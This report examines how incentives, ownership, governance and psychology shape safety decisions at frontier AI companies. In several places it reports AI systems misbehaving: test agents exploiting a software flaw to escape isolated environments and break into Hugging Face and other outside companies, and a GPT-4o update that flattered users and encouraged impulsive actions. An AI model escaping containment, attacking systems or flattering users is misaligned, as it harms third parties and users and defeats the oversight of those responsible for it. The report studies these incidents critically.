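# How incentives and psychology shape safety decisions at AI companies

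## Safety decisions at AI companies and the ways to explain them

A frontier AI company trains AI systems that are among the most capable in the world. Only a few such companies exist, and their staff decide, mostly in private, when to train a system, how to test it and whether to release it. A safety decision is any of these choices that changes the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI system. When a safety decision turns out badly, economists, psychologists and sociologists tend to explain it differently, and the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

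Five companies matter most in December 2026. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. Investors value it at about $1.25 trillion, and it has filed confidentially to list its shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*. Google, part of the listed company Alphabet, develops the Gemini models. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, merged in 2026 with his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June. Meta uses AI mostly to strengthen its advertising and social media businesses. Some of these rivals also own stakes in each other. Google, for example, owns about 13.7% of Anthropic. These differences in ownership affect safety decisions because they determine who gains from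 an early release and who can overrule a chief executive.

### Who takes which decision

Six safety decisions recur at these companies, and different people usually take them.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Start, continue or stop a training run | Research leads, with safety and security staff | Research leads day to day; executives for a company-wide halt |
| Set a danger threshold | Safety teams | Executives, on the advice of a safety committee |
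| Judge test results | Safety teams, who run the tests and write them up | A safety committee, subject to executives |
| Release a model | A safety committee, which recommends | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse |
| Use a model internally | Research and safety teams | Safety reviewers, subject to executives |
| Disclose an incident | Response teams and lawyers | Executives, within legal deadlines |

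Much of this division of labour comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and other companies may divide the work differently. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Whoever makes that decision also appoints the committee's members and chair for one-year terms, so they owe their positions to the person they advise. That person may also decide without the committee. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI's documents are less clear about who halts a training run or decides what to tell the public about an incident, though executives probably do both.

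Recent events include examples of most of these decisions. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Anthropic delayed the pre-training (the first and broadest phase of training) of new frontier models by six weeks. It told the news site TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The two companies slowed down within months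 of each other and gave different reasons, and outsiders have little other evidence of why they did so.

Judging test results can take weeks. OpenAI first announced that its model Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability, then gathered more evidence, and concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that it had. Internal use has become a separate decision. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from sealed-off research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI has gone less far on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and presents its guidelines as initial.

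### Safety frameworks

Most of these decisions refer to a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks contain measures to prevent misuse after release and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

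OpenAI's version has two thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking until safeguards reduce the risk enough. "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well, and under the 2025 text the company must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. People have to apply the thresholds, because automated tests only indicate that a model may have crossed one. The committee then makes a holistic judgement on all the evidence.

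The company also writes its own definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A company can also change its framework, so the people whose safety decisions it constrains can rewrite those constraints. In August 2026, with Astra close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

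### Four levels of analysis

A decision can result from one person's judgement, a group's discussion, an organisation's routines, or the relations between companies. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) records a workshop of organisational researchers whose examples fit these four categories fairly well, though none concerns a frontier AI company.

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed the fear of seeming incompetent among the reasons why individuals keep safety concerns to themselves. In groups, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described how data scientists with little standing in a mixed team gave way on analytical practices they thought important. Cristina Banks of Berkeley pointed out that when organisations reward staff for having no accidents, they also reward them for not reporting any. For relations between companies, the nearest case is high-frequency trading,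 where Tara Behrend of Michigan State University said pressure to perform nearly brought down the financial market.

A level of analysis locates a cause. It leaves open whether anyone intended the result.

### Three explanations of one bad decision

Suppose a company releases a model three weeks ahead of schedule, with one test unfinished. Outside experts are still trying to get the model to plan a cyberattack. Some weeks later, a criminal gang succeeds, using a method the experts had not yet tried.

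One explanation is that the decision benefited the person who made it. Suppose that releasing a product three weeks early is worth $300 million to the company, and that the chief executive correctly estimates a 1% chance that this causes a disaster. A disaster would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The company's expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the early release leaves it $200 million better off on average. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $1 billion, more than three times the gain. The cause is incentive misalignment, a gap between what the company is rewarded for and what would serve those who bear the risk, rather than a mistake by the chief executive.

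The chief executive may instead have made an error of judgement. Her values would satisfy most critics, and she counts the full $100 billion of harm. But because several earlier tests came back clean, she puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. The expected harm then looks like $100 million against a gain of $300 million, so the release seems right for everybody.

The remaining possibility is that an organisational process produced the outcome without anyone choosing it. In this case, the engineers free up computers eight days early and bring the release forward to match. The product team brings it forward another six days to avoid a holiday, and the press office another seven to catch a conference. A different person approves each change, for a sensible reason. The review form has a column for findings that should block a release, but it is empty because an unfinished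 test has no findings. The chief executive signs, although nobody has weighed the three weeks gained against the missing test.

The three stories call for different remedies. A fine that raised the company's own loss from $10 billion to $40 billion would stop the calculating executive, because 1% of $40 billion is more than she stands to gain. It would not stop the mistaken executive, who already counts the whole $100 billion and needs a better estimate, perhaps from someone with no stake in the launch date. In the story of the moving dates, the simplest fix is to add a column to the form that lists tests still running.

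Real cases mix the three explanations. An executive who wants the launch may come to believe the low estimate because she wants it, so her decision is both a calculation and an error. Each explanation can also involve more than one level. The $300 million may be at stake only because a rival has a model due the same month, and a whole committee can share a bad estimate. Evidence of what the people involved knew and wrote down before the release would help to tell the explanations apart. Scholars have had the same debate about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and they call the kind of executive in the first story an "amoral calculator".

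### Whether responsible employees make a responsible company

People who know staff at these companies often find them thoughtful and worried about the right things. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that this doesn't mean the companies will behave responsibly.

A company can lose no more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for its finances. Suppose it must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit if the world survives, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble costs it 10% of that value on average and the safe choice costs 20%. A company that followed its financial interest would gamble, even if every employee preferred the safe choice.

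The essay then describes several ways the company might reach this outcome without anyone intending harm. One is selective hiring. Suppose the true danger is 10%, applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only those who put it below 5% want the job or get it. The average estimate inside the company is then 2.5%, and the company takes the gamble in good faith. Another affects employees who do see the danger. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who will comply, an objector loses the job and changes nothing, unless the others object too. Information can also be split between teams. If recognising the risk takes three facts and three teams know one each, nobody is alarmed. The essay also lists executives' duty to shareholders and the habit of promoting and funding whatever helps revenue. None of this requires a plan, because firms that happen to have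 such habits may do better than firms that lack them.

In the example of the invented release, such a company behaves as though someone had made the selfish calculation, even though its staff only made honest errors and followed ordinary procedures. So neither a company's conduct nor the character of its staff is enough on its own to show which explanation holds.

The argument shows that decent employees do not guarantee a responsible company. It includes no measurements, and it does not show how strong any of the mechanisms is or that any particular company is irresponsible. The author calls the list of mechanisms an "existence proof" and allows that the overall effect inside real companies could favour responsible behaviour.

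In the replies to the essay, a commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee thinks that selective hiring is very real, because many people who fear extinction refuse to join and many who care a great deal leave under the stress. The same person doubts that keeping teams apart explains much so far, and knows of hardly anyone who could be said to have been fired over such fears. These are one person's guesses. Another commenter questions the premise that employees prefer the safe course. Many may not, because they believe that weakening their company would hand its power to someone worse. They would then be backing the gamble on purpose, and it would be a mistake to say the company had overruled them. The commenter notes that staff at several competing companies hold this belief, each about their own, which makes it harder to defend.

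### How little research comes from inside

Direct psychological research on safety decisions inside frontier AI companies is scarce. Even basic facts about who does what can be hard to establish. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and speed before safety, but this is one side's claim in a lawsuit rather than a finding about the culture.

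OpenAI has recently given outsiders more access, signing agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they will examine the models, training runs, monitoring and other safeguards, but doesn't list how staff make decisions. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will talk to employees. According to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish findings that rest on those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a finding, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

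So most of the psychology comes from other fields, and applying each finding to AI companies requires an argument. Banks's point about accident-free bonuses applies to an AI company only if people there lose something by reporting a problem, which depends on the company's pay and promotions. Hospitals also differ from AI companies in how often harm occurs. David Bates of Harvard told the National Academies workshop about a study in which one in four hospital inpatients had suffered some harm. When harm is that common, researchers can change a procedure and count the harms that follow. The harms that frontier companies most want to prevent have not happened yet, so their safety teams learn from near misses and test results, and have much more room to disagree about what those mean.

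## Incentives that reward speed more than safety

What an AI company rewards determines whether its people lose something by slowing it down. Incentive misalignment is a gap between a person's rewards and the interests of those who bear the risk. It is a feature of the person's position, so even someone who isn't greedy and judges evidence without bias can face it.

Owning shares can give even an unselfish person who judges risks correctly a reason to release a product early. For example, a head of product might live modestly and have promised all her shares to a charity that buys malaria nets. If an early release raises the share price, the charity can buy more nets. She may resist this incentive, or it may slowly change what she believes, but replacing her with someone less greedy or better at forecasting would not remove it. Pledges like hers exist at Anthropic. The company is giving employees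 a special class of voting shares, and according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, these go almost entirely to staff in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

### Principals and agents

Economists call a narrower version of this gap the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, and the problem arises when the two want different things and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Most owners, for example, can't watch all of a manager's work, so they can't pay directly for the work they want. They pay instead for results they can see, such as sales, and the manager works towards those.

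At a frontier AI company, shareholders delegate to a board, the board to a chief executive, and the chief executive to research and product leads. Each knows less than the person below about how thorough the testing was. Members of the public bear much of the risk, but they are not principals because they have no contract with anyone in the chain. In the earlier example of the three-week early release, the calculating chief executive did what her shareholders would have wanted, so a better contract between her and them would not have protected anyone else.

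### When a company can measure only part of the work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the theory to jobs with several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In the model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks that both benefit her employer. The employer can measure one task well and the other badly or not at all, so it ties pay to the first. The more effort she puts into one task, the more tiring the other becomes. A bonus for the measured task therefore increases her effort on that task and reduces her effort on the other.

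Suppose an engineer on a flat salary willingly spends 20 hours a week preparing a model for release and 20 hours checking it for dangerous behaviour. Changing these hours by *x* and *y* respectively causes her strain equivalent to losing 5(*x*² + *xy* + *y*²) dollars. The company can track release work through milestones, but it has no such measure for checks, because careful and careless checks both usually find nothing. It offers her $60 for each extra hour of release work.

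She now wants to maximize 60*x* − 5(*x*² + *xy* + *y*²). For any *x*, her best *y* is −*x*/2, so she gives up half an hour of checks for every extra hour of release work. The best *x* is then 8, which means 28 hours of release work and 16 of checks. She earns $480 more, but the strain is equivalent to losing $240, so her net gain is $240. If she had kept all 20 hours of checks, her net gain would have been at most $180.

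The bonus may still suit the company. Suppose an hour of release work is worth $100 to it and an hour of checks $80. The best bonus is the value of an hour of release work minus half the value of an hour of checks, or $100 − $40 = $60. This leaves out chance and the engineer's dislike of uncertain pay, both of which would lower the figure. If an hour of checks were worth $200, the best bonus would be zero, and the company should pay a flat salary even though it could measure release work perfectly.

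But the $80 counts only the harm that the company itself would pay for. Suppose an hour of checks is worth $300 when harm to everyone is included. The same bonus then produces $800 of faster work but loses $1,200 of safety. The company has designed its pay correctly for its own interests, but the result is bad for everyone taken together.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for measured work, or giving the two tasks to different people so that paying one person a flat salary doesn't weaken the other's incentives. Separate safety teams partly follow the second idea, although their members usually own shares in the company too. Both remedies rely on the model's assumption that people will willingly do some unrewarded work. The paper is mathematical, and it is an open question how strongly the effect operates among AI engineers.

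Steven Kerr, a management scholar, had described the same pattern less formally in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities, for example, hoped for good teaching but rewarded published research. Kerr thought managers often create such systems because they are drawn to objective measures and visible behaviour. If he is right, some companies could fix the problem once somebody pointed it out, but the company in the example above would have no reason to change its bonus, because the bonus is working as it should.

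### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of one failed release shows that the company gave measured results more weight than unmeasured ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), four days later.

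Part of the cause was a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which OpenAI added to the reinforcement learning for this update. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI was rewarding approval while hoping for help, the kind of mismatch Kerr described. OpenAI believes that the new rating and other changes together weakened the main rating, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

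In the review before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it.

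OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' impressions. It released the model because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company promised to treat behaviour such as deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence against a model is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

The review is good evidence that OpenAI gave numbers more weight than impressions, but much weaker evidence that anyone's financial interest caused the decision. OpenAI wrote nothing about bonuses, revenue targets or a deadline, and a reviewer with no stake in the release might also have trusted the users over a vague unease. But the company wrote the review itself, days after an embarrassing failure, and an honest mistake is the more flattering explanation. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator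 would need to know what the people who made the decision expected to gain from releasing on time and what they stood to lose from a delay.

### What Anthropic's staff and founders own

Far more is public about the financial interests at Anthropic, because the company had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

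Much of the staff's wealth is in options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price. Anthropic disclosed that on 30 September option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on options to buy shares at an average of $2.91. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that about $73 billion of that was on options they could already exercise. The filing does not show how the gains are divided. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested stock before tax. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 non-founders have at least $100 million. Both figures come from models, and Reuters could not verify them.

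Employees also receive restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. At Anthropic, most of them require four years of service and a performance condition. That condition was the stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. So until November, anything that threatened to postpone the listing also threatened the pay of staff who held these units. Private technology companies often use such a condition to spare staff from owing tax on shares they cannot yet sell, although the arrangement looks like a case of Kerr's folly.

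Chief executive Dario Amodei's units had the same condition. Financial Express reports that his 2025 pay was $17.96 million, including $654,167 in salary.

Other terms discourage haste. Employees could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company's annual results. After that, most must set the price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait at least 60 days before the sale goes through. A release that raises the share price for only two weeks is therefore worth little to them, and a scandal before they sell would hurt them.

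The seven founders own much more. The amended prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares for each of them, including some options and stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth slightly more than $20 billion, which matches the figure in a syndicated opinion column carried by NDTV. Together, their shares total about 1.7 billion, or a little over 9% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion.

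### Who can overrule them

Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share has no claim on profits. The founders decide by majority how to cast its votes, so any four of them control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

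Anthropic has also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove most of the board. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose.

| Holder | Gains from a higher share price | Voting power |
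|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | Yes, through their ordinary shares | 50.1% of general votes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| Public shareholders | Yes | One vote per share, within the other 49.9% |
| Employees | Yes, through options and stock units | Extra votes on certain limited matters |
| Strategic business partners | Yes | Almost none |

This arrangement removes one source of pressure, because shareholders who are impatient with a delay cannot vote the founders out. The founders still have their own interest in the share price, and the company relies on the Trust to counter it. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it appoints, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that those directors have made up a majority of the board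 since April 2026.

The directors have more at stake in the share price than the trustees do. The Trust's chair, Neil Shah, receives a fixed annual fee, but under a policy from September 2026 outside directors receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock awards, Financial Express reports. One outside director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee on executive pay. He also sits on the board's two-person safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He could therefore press for executives' pay to depend on safety.

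The Trust has not publicly gone against the founders, so it is unknown how far it would go. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The best-known trustees are Shah, who comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

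OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation controlled by a body that is supposed to guard its mission, in its case a non-profit foundation. It has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, so outsiders cannot compare its staff's equity or its spending commitments with Anthropic's. Its structure partly depends on an agreement it reached with state attorneys general in October 2025. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement should the structure lower the price investors would pay. That is a prediction, but the weakness is real, because a company that needs outside money has a reason to loosen constraints that make investors hesitate.

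### Bills that come due whatever happens

Anthropic needs money mainly to pay for computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amended filing in which the company's commitments to buy computing power reached $895.4 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can't cancel most of its large cloud contracts, and it must pay for some of them regardless of how much computing it uses. It can meet these bills only if revenue keeps growing fast, and that growth depends on customers preferring its models to rivals' models.

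This creates pressure for speed in general, but less pressure to release a model in any particular week. Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and sold about $79 billion of new shares in November. It can afford to hold back a model for a month, and its existing models would keep earning revenue during the delay. A policy of always being several months behind competitors would threaten the company far more.

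Growth has also changed who works at Anthropic. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five joined in between. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, written for Fortune, that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

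Five sources cannot establish what 5,000 people think, and people who have left may be more critical than those who stayed. The headcount is stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. When Anthropic was small and its stock was worth little, people had few reasons to join except interest in the work and its mission. Someone who joined in 2026 may care just as much about safety, but the prospect of a lucrative stock market listing would also have attracted people who cared less.

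### What a $10 million stake rewards

Suppose an employee with a say in release decisions owns $10 million of stock, and an earlier release would raise its value by 5%, or $500,000. The 5% is only an assumption, but with it we can ask how much extra risk would cancel the gain.

If she can lose only the stock, a disaster would cost her $10.5 million. The early release stops being worthwhile for her once it adds more than a 4.8% chance of disaster, or about 1 in 21. If the disaster would also kill her, she should accept much less added risk. Say she would pay $1 million to avoid a 1% chance of death, which values her life at $100 million. Her loss in a disaster would then be equivalent to $110.5 million, and an added chance of about 0.45%, or 1 in 220, would cancel her gain from the early release.

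Now suppose that the disaster would kill a million people, including her. She is indifferent between releasing early and waiting when the chance of disaster is 0.45%, which means an expected 4,500 deaths. She counts only her own life, and the share price doesn't require her to count the others, since the company would not pay for most of the harm. If she valued each of the other lives at just $1,000, the risk she would accept would fall to about a tenth of that level.

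The same 5% would give a founder with $20 billion about $1 billion, or 2,000 times as much. The temptation may not grow in proportion, because another billion would make little difference to the founder's life. For the very rich, control of the company or its standing against rivals may matter more than the money.

### Evidence that money does not settle the matter

Some employees say they would choose differently from the woman in the example. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Someone with a $10 million stake who meant this literally would value survival at $1 billion or more, so an added risk of 0.05% would be enough to cancel the $500,000. Nobody had offered Thomas such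 a trade, so his post shows only what he believes he would do. The resignation that month of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left over the dangers of AI, is stronger evidence, because leaving a company two months before its listing can be expensive.

Companies have also accepted delays. OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days and Anthropic postponed pre-training for six weeks, time they could have spent on new models. Neither case proves that safety outweighed money. OpenAI had just had a serious security failure, and another could have damaged its plans to go public. Some sceptics quoted by Hindustan Times similarly argue that the two companies had financial reasons to delay going public. A delay is better evidence that a company cares about people outside it when the delay costs the company more than the accident would have. Neither company has published the figures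 needed for this comparison.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies routinely list anything that could lower the share price, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic has kept the option of making such decisions. thezvi thinks the full filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal business.

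Safety can also be profitable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that the company's public-benefit duties could lead some investors to value the stock at a discount.

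Amodei's argument is most convincing for faults that hurt the customer. A bank that buys a model will notice if it leaks account details, and will take its business elsewhere. The bank has less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the model to design a weapon, since most of the victims would not be the bank's customers. Customers may even like a harmful fault. Users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before release preferred it, so at that stage commercial pressure favoured the less safe model.

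## How people inside the companies judge risk

Two executives with the same pay and shares can disagree about a release because one thinks it is more dangerous. Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm would be, which can differ from the actual risk. Risk tolerance is how much danger the person will accept for a given benefit.

Suppose two directors both estimate a 2% chance that a release leads to a serious cyberattack. One would accept up to 5% for a model that speeds up medical research, and the other no more than 0.5%. They will vote differently even though they agree on the size of the risk, and another month of testing may not help. If they instead shared a limit of 1%, but one estimated the risk at 0.5% and the other at 2%, better tests could settle the argument.

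A person's choice to work at an AI company doesn't show how large they think the risk is or how much risk they would accept. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

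### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies of why people fear some hazards more than others. People rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, and researchers looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Two dimensions, "dread risk" and "unknown risk", explained much of the pattern. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

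Ordinary people's risk ratings depended mostly on dread, while experts' ratings followed the number of deaths expected each year. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th.

Extinction caused by AI would probably score high on both dread and novelty. The experts in Slovic's work judged risk differently from the public because they relied on yearly death tolls, and AI researchers have no such toll to consult. Slovic did not study AI, but AI researchers' estimates may depend on dread and novelty as much as the public's do.

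### Optimism about one's own company

Optimism bias is the tendency to judge bad events less likely, and good events more likely, than the evidence warrants. Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events* (1980) found that students, on average, thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes, which cannot be true of the whole group. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that unbiased people could give the same answers. If a few people face most of a risk, most people really are below average, and a short rating scale can't record how far above average the few are, so the group's average answer comes out too low.

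Employees of an AI company could compare it with its rivals in the same way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers at Anthropic initially took the incident as proof that their approach was safer, Hindustan Times reports. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Anthropic might still be the safer company on average, but its researchers had drawn that conclusion before they knew about Anthropic's incidents.

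### What ten clean releases can teach

People treat a rare event differently depending on whether they have read its odds or learned them from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. In an experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. When the researchers stated the odds, 36% chose the gamble. Other participants had to learn the odds by sampling each option as often as they liked, and 72% of them chose the gamble.

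One reason is that they took few samples, typically about 15 across both options. Someone who drew seven times from the gamble would have a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

A company's release history is a small sample. Suppose each release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of ten releases without serious harm is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Most companies in this position would have caused no serious harm, and their staff might come to feel that releases are safe, particularly if they count near misses as successes.

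A record of releases without an accident should reassure managers only a little. Suppose a manager initially thinks the risk of an accident per release is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The chance of ten releases without an accident is 60% if the risk is 5%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, ten such releases lower the probability that the true risk is 5% from 50% to 60 ÷ (60 + 99), or 38%. The company would need 59 releases before a 5% risk had less than a 5% chance of causing no accidents. These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same, but each new model is usually more capable than the last.

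Experience can also make people overestimate a risk. They often give too much weight to a rare event they have seen recently, so a researcher who watched an agent break out of a test last month may think another escape is more likely than it is.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

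In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, though retellings often leave this out. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

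The low response rate could skew the results if worried researchers were more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned alarmist. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. A bigger weakness for understanding safety decisions is that the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, because their employers now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew on. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

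More recent surveys are much smaller. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control was before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the chance at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and some said too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

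People who give a high estimate of the risk do not always want to slow down. AI Impacts also asked respondents which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least 17% put the chance of disaster at 10% or more but did not choose a slower pace. Some of them may be willing to accept a high risk, while others may doubt that slowing down would reduce it.

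The public seems more afraid. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% might call that "somewhat likely", so the poll isn't directly comparable with a median of 10%. Portfolio describes two surveys that asked experts and the public the same questions. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate project, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. So people outside the field tend to expect less from AI and fear it more, which fits Slovic's account of dread.

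### Why the numbers move with the wording

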